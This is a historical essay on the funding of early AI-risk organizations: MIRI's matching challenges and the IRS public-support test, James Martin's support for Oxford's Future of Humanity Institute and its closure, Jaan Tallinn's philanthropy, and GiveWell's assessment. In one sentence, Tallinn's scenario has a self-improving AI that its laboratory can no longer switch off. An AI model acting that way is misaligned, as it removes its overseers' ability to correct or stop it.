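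There is little evidence that the Visiting Fellows Program brought in donors, apart from the staff's own estimate that it had almost paid for itself. It did bring in a fundraiser, Luke Muehlhauser, a popular writer on LessWrong who came as a visiting fellow in 2011. That summer, a LessWrong post asked readers to help pay for hiring him and to write "Yay for Luke!" on their cheques. He became executive director that November.

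MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014) is an anonymous LessWrong reader's account of deciding, after four months of reflection, to give to a small institute that most AI researchers ignored. To the reader's surprise, a critique of the institute by Holden Karnofsky had increased their trust in it. The reader thought several of his objections were plainly mistaken, saw Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser reject them for similar reasons, and concluded that few capable people understood the problem. The reader acknowledged that someone who had learned the subject from Yudkowsky was likely to favour his side, and that dismissing the arguments of very smart people so quickly was a warning sign. MIRI chose the story to explain a successful year, so it is not evidence about readers who weighed the same arguments and decided not to give.

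### The summer 2011 challenge

Most small gifts arrived during matching challenges. The amount on offer rose from $100,000 in February 2010 to $125,000 in 2011, $150,000 in the summer of 2012 and $250,000 in the winter of 2013, when Thiel provided the match. Sympathetic bloggers spread the appeals. In *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*, posted on the last day of the February 2010 challenge, Khan (2010) told readers of his science blog that the institute was still $11,840 short. He thought the appeal was worth posting because about a third of his readers were sympathetic to transhumanism.

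In the summer 2011 challenge, nineteen named backers promised to match every donation made by August 31, up to a total of $125,000, or about $6,600 each if split equally. If the challenge succeeded, the institute would have $250,000 for research and the October Singularity Summit. The backers included Evans, Schwall, Zahra, the PayPal co-founder Luke Nosek, a start-up called Quixey, a member of the institute's own staff, and "Clippy", a LessWrong user who wrote in the character of an AI that wants to make paperclips.

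Donations came in slowly. When the total stood at $39,000, Yudkowsky called it "somewhat worrying" and offered his Harry Potter readers an incentive. He would publish a chapter every six days, then every five once donations reached $50,000, every four at $75,000, and every three if the challenge met its goal.

Some donors described their gifts in the comments under the appeal on LessWrong. One gave $5,100, the entire balance of a bank account. Another gave $1,047 and had Google match it. A third, who had donated 26 percent of their gross income the year before, said they were not an ascetic and had a Netflix subscription.

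Others questioned whether this was the best use of the money. One reader thought malaria nets might do more good. Another answered that donors should first decide whether to work on existential risk at all, and then compare the institute with other groups working on it.

The readers also discussed a presentation's claim that each dollar donated would save eight lives. One of them calculated that, with a world population of several billion, each dollar would need to reduce the chance of human extinction by about one in a billion. Doubling the institute's budget for a year would then have roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing extinction. The reader didn't find this obviously crazy, but thought it was too much to credit to an organization merely because it claimed to be reducing the risk.

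### Did the match add any money?

One reader objected to the matching challenge. The backers were mostly regular donors, and the appeal implied that they would keep their money unless other people gave. The reader asked whether they had agreed to spend it on something else otherwise. If not, they would probably give it to the institute anyway, and a small donor who believed that the match doubled their gift would be mistaken.

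A reader who appears to have been one of the backers replied that he had set aside $1,100 and that his employer, Microsoft, would match whatever he gave. If the challenge met its goal, he would give all of it. If it reached only 80 percent, he would give 80 percent and spend the rest on a party he would not otherwise have held. Each dollar he matched would therefore bring in two more, one from him and one from Microsoft.

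This was a good answer for his own share, but his share was only about 1 percent of the fund. He called the plan "totally non-binding" and had changed it after reading the objection, though he estimated that his earlier plan would have had nearly the same effect. Nothing similar is known about the other backers. The condition may have made a real difference in 2007, since Thiel appears to have paid only half the maximum he had pledged.

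Even if every backer was sincere, a gift increased the total match only if the challenge would otherwise have fallen short. For example, if other people were going to give $124,000 of the $125,000, an extra $1,000 would bring in another $1,000 from the backers. With $39,000 raised, a shortfall looked possible, so donors had some reason to think their gifts would increase the match.

There is better evidence that matching challenges changed when people gave. One LessWrong reader complained that the deadline created artificial urgency, since there had been a similar challenge before and would surely be others, but donated anyway. The anonymous donor whose story MIRI published had already decided that the cause was important but kept putting off the gift. This donor wrote that the summer matching challenge "finally forced my hand". Getting the money sooner was useful in itself, because the institute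 had less than a year's spending in reserve.

MIRI later used a higher match to get people to give more. *MIRI’s Winter 2013 Matching Challenge* (2013) offered three dollars for every dollar from new large donors and urged anyone who had given less than $5,000 so far to give or pledge at least that much.

### The public support test

Another reader answered the objection by quoting an older appeal from the institute. In it, the institute explained that US tax law limits how heavily a public charity can depend on large donors, and warned that it was running short of public support. Besides providing money, small gifts therefore helped the institute stay within that limit.

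The IRS sets out the calculation in Schedule A, an attachment to Form 990. A charity adds up its support over five years, the current one and the previous four. (Until 2008 the rule used four years, the period given in the old appeal.) Each donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of that total. Gifts from governments and other publicly supported charities count in full. The calculation generally excludes income from a charity's own activities, such as conference tickets.

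For ordinary donors, let T be the total support over the period and let g₁, g₂ and so on be the amount each donor gave. Then:

public share = [min(g₁, 0.02T) + min(g₂, 0.02T) + …] ÷ T

The public share must normally reach one third. A charity below that level can still qualify with at least 10 percent if it is organized to keep attracting public support and other facts count in its favour, such as a board that represents the wider public. A charity that fails both tests two years in a row generally becomes a private foundation. It then faces stricter rules, and its donors can deduct less of their giving.

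Suppose a charity receives $3 million over the five years. One donor gives $1.4 million, a second gives $1 million, and many small donors give the remaining $600,000. The limit per donor is 2 percent of $3 million, or $60,000, so the two large donors' $2.4 million adds only $120,000 to public support. If no small donor gave more than $60,000, all of their $600,000 counts. Public support is then $720,000, or 24 percent of the total. This is less than one-third, so the charity has to rely on the 10 percent rule, which has extra conditions.

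The share would fall further if the two large donors gave more and rise if small donors did. To reach one third without turning away any of the $2.4 million, the charity would need about $996,000 from small donors instead of $600,000. For every dollar from small donors, it can accept up to $2.41 from the two large donors and still reach one third, or up to $15.67 under the 10 percent rule. This extra room is useful only if the charity is close to the limit and its large donors want to give more.

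The number of large donors also matters. A charity with one donor would have a public share of 2 percent, however much that person gave. A charity funded entirely by donors above the limit would need at least 17 of them to reach one third. Spreading a matching fund across many backers, as the institute did in 2011, therefore had a tax advantage. With a limit of $60,000, a single backer giving the whole $125,000 would have added only $60,000 to public support. The same sum from nineteen backers could count in full if none of them gave more than $60,000 over the whole period.

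Fundraising figures for the year from March 2013 give a rough idea of how much smaller donors helped MIRI's public support. McCaleb, Thiel and Tallinn gave $875,000 between them. If that year were the whole measuring period, only about $94,000 of their money would count as public support. Gifts from other donors could still bring the public share to about 50 percent, or somewhat less if some of those donors also exceeded the limit.

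## James Martin and the private money behind the Future of Humanity Institute

Most of FHI's early money came from James Martin, a technology author who became one of the University of Oxford's largest benefactors. He endowed a school within the university, and the school decided how much FHI would get and for how long.

### Martin's gift to Oxford

Martin studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and became rich by writing, lecturing and consulting on information technology. He wrote more than 100 books. The best known, *The Wired Society*, appeared in the late 1970s and described how computers and telecommunications would change people's lives, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin*.

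In June 2005 Martin gave Oxford £60 million, or about $100 million, to set up the James Martin 21st Century School, which later became the Oxford Martin School. *Oxford tackles the future* (Guinnessy, 2005) reported that he made the gift because he thought university researchers had become too specialized, and he wanted people from different disciplines to work together on humanity's biggest problems. The university invested the money to produce about £3 million a year for research in perpetuity, according to The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems*.

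*The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) puts the gift at more than £70 million. An earlier promise may explain the difference from the £60 million figure. Times Higher Education reported that Martin had offered Oxford £670,000 a year for an Institute for Science and Civilisation. At the 5 percent return expected from the larger gift, that income would require about £13 million in capital, which would bring the total to about £73 million.

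In March 2009 Martin offered to match up to $50 million in new donations to the school. The Oxford Martin School announced that thirty donors had given the full amount within a year. The money paid for 19 projects that then joined the school, so an existing institute such as FHI may have gained little from it. By the time Martin died in June 2013, he had given Oxford well over £100 million, according to the student newspaper Cherwell.

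The school had a director, a small staff and about ten fellows at its centre, and research institutes around them, each with its own subject. Future Now, a blog of the Institute for the Future, called these institutes "changeable spokes". The school's endowment was permanent, but no institute had a permanent share of it.

### How much reached FHI

Nick Bostrom had been a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy since 2003, and Martin had produced a documentary that featured him. Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher, told Bostrom that Martin planned to fund research on the future. Bostrom then made his case to the university's fundraising office. He remembers no single turning point, though people at FHI liked to say that he won Martin over at a dinner for donors. Ough heard that story only second-hand.

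The first grant was enough to pay a few people for three years. The school then extended it, and FHI received £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, according to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). That was about 6 percent of what the endowment should have produced over that period. In 2011 FHI secured another £1.2 million, for 2012 to 2014, through FutureTech, a new programme on the impacts of future technology that Bostrom also directed.

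The £2.5 million total was worth roughly $4 million, more than twice what MIRI lists from the Thiel Foundation over its whole history. The comparison overstates Martin's contribution to work on AI risk, because FHI spent much of its early effort on other subjects.

Sources give three dates for the end of the school's support. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* says that direct funding stopped in 2012, Sandberg's figures run to 2014, and Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015. The earliest date probably marks the end of the original grant, since the later money went through FutureTech. FHI may have spent the last of that money in 2015.

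Martin took a personal interest in FHI, speaking up for it on his visits to Oxford and attending its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. He called this a "make or break century", a view that fit the institute's work on extinction. But while the Singularity Institute's income depended on Peter Thiel's continued interest, FHI's depended on whether the school renewed its grant. The school kept paying after Martin died.

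### FHI's income to 2016

FHI issued three reports on its achievements between 2007 and 2010, then apparently none until after 2015. The best source for the later years is a footnote in Sandberg's final report. The table combines his figures with those in Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, which summarizes the early reports.

| Source of money | Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
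| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | Starting and running FHI |
| Martin School, FutureTech | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change |
| A private donor | Alongside FutureTech | £225,000 | Supplement to FutureTech |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000, which may include the £225,000 | Varied |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Shared errors in insurers' models |
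| European Union | 2006–2008 | No figure | Ethics of human enhancement |
| Leverhulme Trust | From about 2014 | No figure | Ethics of population size |
| FLI, mostly for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre | Awarded 2015 | $1.8 million | AI safety and strategy |
| European Research Council | Awarded 2015 | €2 million | Decisions under deep uncertainty |

Sandberg writes that 60 percent of the funding from 2005 to 2016 came from the Martin School, 20 percent from Amlin and 20 percent from private donors. His sums fit those percentages and total £4.16 million, or £4.39 million if the £225,000 was a separate gift.

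But the division leaves out the last four rows of the table. The two awards from 2015 alone were worth about £2.6 million at the exchange rates of the time. Counting them in full would cut the Martin School's share to between 35 and 40 percent. FHI probably spent most of that money after 2016, which may be why Sandberg excluded it. His 60 percent is a reasonable estimate of how much FHI relied on the school before 2015, though the European Union grant would lower it somewhat.

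His figures also agree with an outside estimate. If FutureTech and Amlin each paid in equal yearly amounts, together they gave £625,000 to £700,000 a year in 2013 and 2014. That is slightly more than $1 million, close to Open Philanthropy's estimate of FHI's annual budget.

Individual donors are harder to identify. Rice lists three unnamed philanthropists and the Bright Horizons Foundation for 2008–09, and about ten private gifts for 2008–10. In October 2014 FHI thanked the Investling Group for a donation but did not publish the amount. The name of the Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Safety also suggests a gift.

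FHI sought money from some of the same people as MIRI. In September 2014 Daniel Dewey, one of its researchers, told LessWrong readers that the institute could use their money. A reader had already published a comparison of the two as places to donate, and FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, answered questions in the comments. FHI seems to have raised much less this way than MIRI did. Individuals gave FHI £760,000, or about $1.2 million, in roughly ten years. MIRI's smaller donors gave more than half that amount in a single year.

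### Money with and without conditions

For its first few years FHI had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom. The European Union grant paid for work on drugs and other methods that might improve human thinking. Sandberg recalled that the staff produced what the grant required while trying to protect time for the questions they cared about most.

In June 2011, LessWrong readers discussed why FHI's research was so scattered. Someone replying on FHI's behalf, whom Sandberg quotes, blamed "the lack of unrestricted funds". Without enough private money, the institute had to apply for academic grants that required less relevant work. The writer feared that private donors would see this work as a reason not to give.

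Amlin's money also came with the task of studying a danger in how insurers estimated losses from catastrophes. They all relied on a few computer models, so an error in one could hurt many companies at once. In 2015 FHI produced a system for scoring this danger. Sandberg considered the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it to another Oxford institute.

The Martin School's conditions were much looser. Its director, Ian Goldin, expected researchers to explain how their findings could change the world, and the school helped them reach policymakers. FutureTech's mandate was to analyse long-range technological change and its effects on society, which left Bostrom free to study almost any subject.

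### Papers, posts and *Superintelligence*

FHI has not said which donor paid for which paper, but the dates show that the school's money helped support the institute while it produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg admits that researchers may have written a fair number of these to satisfy grants.

The work closer to Bostrom's main interests included *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection he edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. A conference that year brought together researchers from many fields, and Eliezer Yudkowsky spoke there.

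Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg also wrote a paper on very small risks. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth. If one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, the possibility of a mistake matters more than the calculated number. The three used this argument to show weaknesses in earlier safety assessments of accelerators, but the argument applies to reassuring estimates of any extreme risk.

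FHI also helped start Overcoming Bias and sponsored LessWrong when it launched. Many of MIRI's larger donors discovered MIRI through these two blogs, so a little of Martin's money may have helped MIRI find donors.

Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became a book of its own, *Superintelligence*. FHI circulated an early manuscript in January 2011 at its first conference specifically about AI. It then hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety. A study group discussed Bostrom's drafts and wrote related papers.

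The Martin School was the largest known source of FHI's income during the five years Bostrom spent on the book. No public account links his salary to a particular grant, but the project probably could not have continued without the school. An ordinary research grant would have tied him to the broader book he had proposed in 2009.

FutureTech also supported work that had little to do with extinction, including Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's study of which jobs computers might take over. Their paper led to the widely repeated claim that 47 percent of jobs were at risk.

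*Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, a year after Martin's death, and Sandberg reports that FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success. Bostrom told Ough that he thought FHI had "lived up to the spirit" of what Martin wanted.

### What Oxford did to a donor's money

Academic funders prefer subjects with a track record and a clear home in one discipline, and FHI's subjects had neither. The Oxford name partly made up for this, and it also helped people outside the university. Yudkowsky had no academic post, but he co-wrote a chapter with Bostrom for a Cambridge University Press handbook, and Ough treats that chapter as the moment Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia.

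In return, FHI had to follow Oxford's hiring rules. Professors from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, so some candidates needed work that other academics would recognize. Sandberg found it nearly impossible to recruit senior people whose subject belonged to another faculty, and very hard to recruit anyone without a conventional academic career. Dismissing someone was also nearly impossible, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and renewed only about 30 percent of them.

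Salary rules limited what the institute could pay its staff, even with donors' money. A Yale law graduate joined as an unpaid intern, did office chores and eventually became a junior administrator on very low pay. Bostrom said the man could easily have got a job at a leading Manhattan law firm. An independent charity could have used a donor's money to pay him more.

Sandberg's main complaint about overhead is staff time. One FHI administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. Getting one small grant into FHI's account took that much work after the funder and the university had both approved it.

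Sometimes the university could not accept the money. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a donor offered to pay for FHI researcher Jan Kulveit to extend his team's forecasts to the whole world. Part of the grant would have gone to software engineers outside Oxford. Accepting it proved too difficult administratively, and the expansion never happened.

### The freeze on hiring and fundraising

These problems worsened when FHI had more money than it could spend. In 2018 Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures promised up to £13.3 million, the largest donation in the Faculty of Philosophy's history. They committed £6 million immediately and reserved the rest for recruiting staff, according to the Oxford Martin School. FHI could therefore collect the full sum only if it could hire.

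FHI grew to around 40 people, more than the faculty that housed it. In late 2020, it had to stop hiring and raising money. Sandberg says the faculty imposed this freeze. It occasionally allowed exceptions, but much of the 2018 grant remained unspent, partly because the faculty had too few administrators to process new appointments.

FHI's staff and the university have given different explanations. Sandberg blames slow decisions and rigid rules for a "gradual suffocation", and some of his colleagues believed the freeze was meant to throttle their work. Oxford has said very little. It told Ough only that it regularly reviews how it organizes research and had decided to close FHI. The faculty's chair, Chris Timpson, declined to comment. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

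That reason is plausible, since a small faculty office was handling the appointments and grants of a larger institute. It is a less convincing reason to stop fundraising, because new gifts might have paid for more administrators. FHI also made enemies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and Sandberg accepts that FHI neglected its relations with the faculty. The Global Priorities Institute, which had similar interests and close ties to effective altruism, survived under the same faculty.

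FHI asked Open Philanthropy, by then its largest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that Oxford reacted badly. The AI governance researchers left the university in 2021 and set up an independent organization. The others discussed leaving too, but valued their association with Oxford. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew their contracts, and FHI closed in April 2024.

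## Jaan Tallinn's giving

Jaan Tallinn gave to both the Singularity Institute and FHI, while Peter Thiel supported mainly the Singularity Institute and James Martin's money reached only FHI. Tallinn also co-founded FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Open Philanthropy's staff found five organizations working on AI risk in 2015, and Tallinn has backed four of them.

### From Skype to AI risk

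Tallinn, an Estonian programmer born in 1972, co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa and then used similar technology to help build Skype. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) describes him as a co-founder of Skype and one of its first engineers. eBay bought the company for $2.6 billion in 2005, two years after its launch, according to *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna* (2026) in the Argentine newspaper Ámbito. Around 2010, Tallinn told a Singularity Summit audience that he had probably just finished the most successful project of his life and was trying to decide what to do next.

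Tallinn came to AI risk through Eliezer Yudkowsky's posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. He was persuaded by the idea of recursive self-improvement, which the mathematician I. J. Good had described in 1965. A machine better than its makers at designing machines could design a better successor, which could then do the same. In 2018 Tallinn gave a more modern version, in which a laboratory trains a system to learn how to learn. The system starts to improve its own learning, and eventually the laboratory can no longer switch it off.

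Tallinn judged the argument as a programmer would. A computer can't fill in the gaps in vague instructions, so he asked whether each step was precise enough for a machine to follow in principle, or whether it relied on a metaphor that conflated different things. He looked for a bug, and if he couldn't find one, he gave the conclusion some probability. He also said programming had taught him humility, because programmers often fix what they are sure is the mistake and find that the program still fails.

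After meeting Yudkowsky, Tallinn looked for people who could prove him wrong. In February 2011, Singularity Institute staff told Karnofsky that he had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good intellectual rebuttal and had found none. This account is second-hand, and the staff had an interest in telling it.

Tallinn's failure to find a rebuttal was a fair reason to take the argument seriously, which is all his own rule required, but it was weak evidence that the argument was right. In the same conversation, Karnofsky said that he too had seen few knockdown answers to the institute's arguments, but that this could be because the people best placed to answer were more or less ignoring them. An AI researcher who thought the subject unworthy of attention was unlikely to have a rebuttal ready for a visitor.

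Tallinn's own account of how his concern began fits the dates better than Kahn's, which traces it to his early investment in the AI company DeepMind. DeepMind started only in 2010, and by that winter Tallinn was already helping to pay for a Singularity Institute fundraiser.

His view became less definite as more researchers entered the field and offered arguments he could not fault. By 2018 he also took seriously the possibility that existing methods would produce systems at or above human level that could not understand their own workings. Such systems would be less likely to redesign themselves suddenly in a laboratory, but humans would no longer be the best planners, and he thought this alone could make the world unstable. He admitted that he missed having one fairly crisp idea of what might go wrong, and he had paid for a project in Berkeley to reconcile the competing ideas.

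### Gifts to 2016

| Recipient | Tallinn's role | Gifts and sums |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute / MIRI | Donor by winter 2010–11 | Shared a $125,000 match with Edwin Evans, 2010–11; gave $100,000 in the year from March 2013 |
| FHI | Donor | Kahn names him as a prominent donor, without a date or sum |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Co-founder in 2012, and funder | Estonian World reports his funding, without a sum |
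| FLI | Co-founder in March 2014, and funder | Estonian World reports his funding, without a sum |

The Tallinn–Evans challenge is his earliest documented gift. In the winter of 2010–11, he and Evans promised to match donations to the Singularity Institute up to $125,000. If other donors gave the full amount, the institute would receive $250,000, about half of what it spent in a year. Tallinn and Evans's $125,000 would have covered eight months of the Visiting Fellows Program. How the two men split the cost is unknown.

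The institute's staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that they had no immediate plans for more funding, though they liked to keep a small surplus for conferences and for hiring talented people they met. They thought a serious project to build Friendly AI could later cost several million dollars a year. The challenge therefore probably gave the institute flexibility more than it funded any particular research. It also brought in a second wealthy supporter at a time when, by the staff's estimates, Thiel was providing more than a third of the institute's income.

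Tallinn gave MIRI $100,000 in the year beginning March 2013. The money helped pay for MIRI's move to full-time research, but it was only about 6 percent of what MIRI raised.

Even if Tallinn had funded the entire 2010–11 match, the two documented gifts would total only $225,000, or 14 percent of the $1,631,447 that MIRI lists for him. The rest came at other times, some of it after 2016, or from matching funds. MIRI also lists $3,372,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $1,101,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, two organizations that Tallinn later used to manage his giving, so his own entry may leave out some of his later contributions.

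Private individuals together gave FHI between £760,000 and £985,000 before 2016. Tallinn was one of several donors, so his share must have been well below that total. Any money he gave without conditions was still valuable, because it reduced FHI's need for grants that required less relevant work.

In 2012 Tallinn founded the Cambridge centre with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, making Cambridge the second British university with a centre for studying existential risk. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) reports that TIME magazine highlighted his part in founding and funding the centre. His initial funding probably paid for a modest start, and in 2015 Open Philanthropy still had no budget figure for the centre.

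To open a centre inside Cambridge, Tallinn needed academics willing to put their names to it, as well as money. Price had heard the arguments about existential risk many times before he took them seriously. In 2018 Tallinn recalled Price writing in The New York Times that he changed his mind because someone known for being practical about software believed them.

FLI's volunteers needed little money to start, and they had an organization in place in time for the Puerto Rico conference and Elon Musk's gift. Tallinn's contribution at that stage probably mattered more for helping to create FLI than for its size.

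### How he chose what to support

Tallinn said in 2018 that his strategy for roughly the previous ten years had been to cultivate diversity. When he met capable people who wanted to reduce existential risk and seemed to share his aims, he gave them a little money to start. If they stayed with the problem, grew and became productive, he gave more. By then he had supported between ten and twenty organizations and projects this way.

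This approach required less certainty than backing a single group. Tallinn could give a small sum to a group whose theory he only half believed and see what it did. It also suited him because he assigned some probability to several accounts of the danger. But productivity is hard to judge in a field with few measurable results, as Karnofsky had found with the Singularity Institute.

Almost all the recipients were nonprofits. Tallinn argued that anyone who pursues two goals at once does less well at each, so an organization that has to make a profit must give up some of the good it could do. He later made an exception for Faculty, a London AI company in which he had already invested. According to Kahn, he gave it cryptocurrency worth about $434,000 in January 2018 and $316,000 in March 2020 for safety research. Tallinn explained that methods for making a medical system's decisions easier to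 understand might also make smarter-than-human systems safer to use. He gave cryptocurrency because selling it first would have meant paying capital gains tax and giving less.

Tallinn deliberately lent his reputation as well as his money. People listened to a co-founder of Skype when they might have ignored the same argument from Yudkowsky, so he publicly repeated the arguments he believed were true. Price's change of mind is the clearest example of this working. Karnofsky also said in February 2011 that a conversation with Tallinn might shift his view of the Singularity Institute, and the two had an exchange later that year.

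Tallinn's career was good evidence that he could follow a technical argument and spot a gap in it, but his endorsement was much weaker evidence about how fast AI would improve or how future systems would behave. Those were the questions on which many AI researchers disagreed with Yudkowsky.

Tallinn also adapted the message to his listeners. By 2018 he thought that mass unemployment was the strangest effect of AI that people could discuss in respectable settings, so he began to describe AI as an environmental risk. Humans can survive only within a narrow range of temperatures, and an AI would have no reason of its own to keep the planet within it. He hoped this would unite countries that disagreed about politics. He had helped draw up a set of AI principles in 2017, and he thought their clause on human rights could keep China from joining, whereas every government has an interest in a habitable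 planet.

In the early years, Tallinn found people to support mainly through personal contact. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2025) recalled that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it was in the Bay Area, with a few more at FHI in Oxford. He found his collaborators there, which helps explain why an Estonian spent so much of his money in California.

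As the sums grew, Tallinn relied more on others to judge where his money should go. By 2018 he was working with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports other groups in the field, to make his giving more institutional. When an interviewer asked where donors should send money, he recommended the careers organization 80,000 Hours and said his own advice would be worse.

Tallinn now gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where panels of evaluators recommend grants for him to make. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of that year's twelve evaluators, and the other three chose to stay anonymous. The main panel included Nate Soares, MIRI's president, Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator. Two smaller panels dealt with fairness and freedom.

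### His giving since 2016

Tallinn's large-scale giving came after the early period. He began to increase it in 2017 because he thought human-level AI might well end the human economy and make his savings worthless. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), he publicly committed to give 20,000 times the year's lowest price of Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, each year from 2020 to 2024. His commitment for 2021 was $14.4 million, and he reported $22 million in grants in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022). For 2024, the latest full year reported, he committed $42 million and gave $51 million in grants, plus $2 million for administration and software. The 2024 grants were more than thirty times the total that MIRI lists for him across all years. He gave over $4 million more in the first quarter of 2025 and pledged at least $10 million to that year's Survival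 and Flourishing Fund round. Outside estimates of his total giving are rougher. Ámbito puts it at more than $140 million for AI safety, biosecurity and research on existential risk, while Estonian World reports that he helped direct about $150 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund alone.

### One donor behind many organizations

Before 2016 Tallinn funded most of the field's organizations but was not the dominant funder of the two largest. Dependence on him became a bigger concern as his giving grew. In 2025 a LessWrong reader thanked him for funding a huge portion, perhaps a majority, of the worthwhile attempts to avert doom. This was an admirer's guess, but it shows how large his role now seems to people in the field.

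One argument for such a donor is that, in the early years, a group that turned down an individual's money often had no institution to turn to. A donor who supports several groups can also keep competing ideas alive. Thiel came to dislike the direction his main recipient in the field had taken, and drifted away. A donor in Tallinn's position can give less to one group and more to another without leaving the field. He can also give before a larger funder is ready to. A member of the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, thanked Tallinn for playing a significant part in starting the project.

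Several organizations could lose Tallinn's support at once. Kahn reported in 2020 that Tallinn kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency, whose price can fall sharply. His five-year pledge gave recipients some idea of what to expect, and he exceeded it in both 2021 and 2024. But he set the minimum in Ether, not dollars. Its dollar value almost tripled between those two years because the price of Ether rose, and it would have shrunk if the price had fallen.

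The organizations may also share the same mistakes. Yudkowsky had persuaded Tallinn, and Tallinn's reputation had helped persuade Price, so the Cambridge centre's existence was not fully independent support for the Singularity Institute's warnings, though an outsider might have taken it that way. Tallinn would presumably answer that he funds different approaches and asks other people to evaluate them. This helps only as far as those people think differently from him and from each other. When MIRI's leaders sit on a panel that advises him, they influence which other groups get money, even if they take no part in decisions about MIRI.

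A very large donor's mistakes also do more harm, and Tallinn acknowledges that good intentions don't prevent it. Replying to a reader of his 2021 overview, he wrote that unexpected side effects could spoil the value of nearly every attempt to improve the long-term future, because such projects often depend on a long chain of causes. He was discussing software, but the point applies equally to founding research centres and publicizing the dangers of AI.

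In 2018 Tallinn said that he could not easily give more to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, because his share of its income would become too large, and that he hoped other donors would join him. He didn't say why too large a share would be a problem, but a likely reason is the public support test, which limits how far a charity can depend on a single donor.

In 2025 Tallinn tried to encourage wider fundraising through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which offered applicants matching pledges that reward a group for raising money elsewhere. He called this an experiment and explained that the fund's money had become "ridiculously contested". Applicants could ignore the offer, so it could do little for a group that preferred to keep relying on him.

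## GiveWell's decision not to recommend the Singularity Institute

Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn relied on their own judgment when they gave to the Singularity Institute. GiveWell, a professional charity evaluator, examined the institute between 2010 and 2012 and declined to recommend it. It investigates charities, recommends a few and publishes its reasons. At the time, GiveWell worked mainly on areas such as international aid, where a charity can repeat activities that have worked before. Its readers kept asking about the institute, so Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, looked into it.

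### The 2010 blog post

As early as June 2010, Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* that he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors. He had read LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and spoken with Michael Vassar, the institute's president. He did believe that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the subject.

A reader asked how any charity that helps people alive today could compete with one that makes extinction even slightly less likely. Karnofsky replied that a project which cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1 percent would deserve a lot of investment, but that he had heard no proposal he expected to make a real difference. It also bothered him that the arguments for such charities would sound equally good no matter what the facts were or who was doing the work.

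He compared giving on these terms to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a stranger demands someone's wallet and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. The victim is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But if the promised benefit is large enough, even a tiny chance of receiving it seems to justify handing over the wallet.

Karnofsky objected to arguments that rested entirely on the size of the promised benefit when nobody had a real estimate. If he trusted the figures, he would act on even a small probability. For example, he would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, which is an expected loss of one life.

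Nick Beckstead, who investigated MIRI for Open Philanthropy six years later, replied that people can know a probability is above some minimum without knowing its exact value. He pointed out that a voter in a swing state may have a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a US presidential election, and that voting can still be reasonable. An effort with the same chance of cutting extinction risk by 1 percent would reduce the risk by one in a billion, and he thought a lifetime of effective donations could achieve that.

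Karnofsky accepted that someone confident that the institute had, say, a 0.01 percent chance of success could reach a different conclusion. He could not put a minimum on that chance himself. So the disagreement was about whether this team could succeed.

### The February 2011 interview

When Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, they too rejected the argument from tiny chances. He told them he agreed that an unfriendly AI could end humanity and that a Friendly one would be enormously beneficial, but he doubted that their work would help create one. The people he knew who seemed best able to judge the institute's arguments disagreed with them for much the same reasons he did.

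He argued that a team with unique insights into AI should be able to sell useful software in harmless areas such as speech recognition or translation. Doing so would bring in money and prestige, and test the team against something other than its own intuitions.

The staff hesitated because such work might also help somebody build a dangerous AI. Their caution was coherent, but outsiders can't tell whether a group is withholding results or never had any. The staff accepted publication in academic journals as another test and said they were working on it.

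The staff had no immediate plans for more funding, so Karnofsky concluded that they were not yet asking GiveWell to send them new donors. He asked instead what to tell existing donors, and whether the institute was, in stock-market terms, a "hold" or a "sell".

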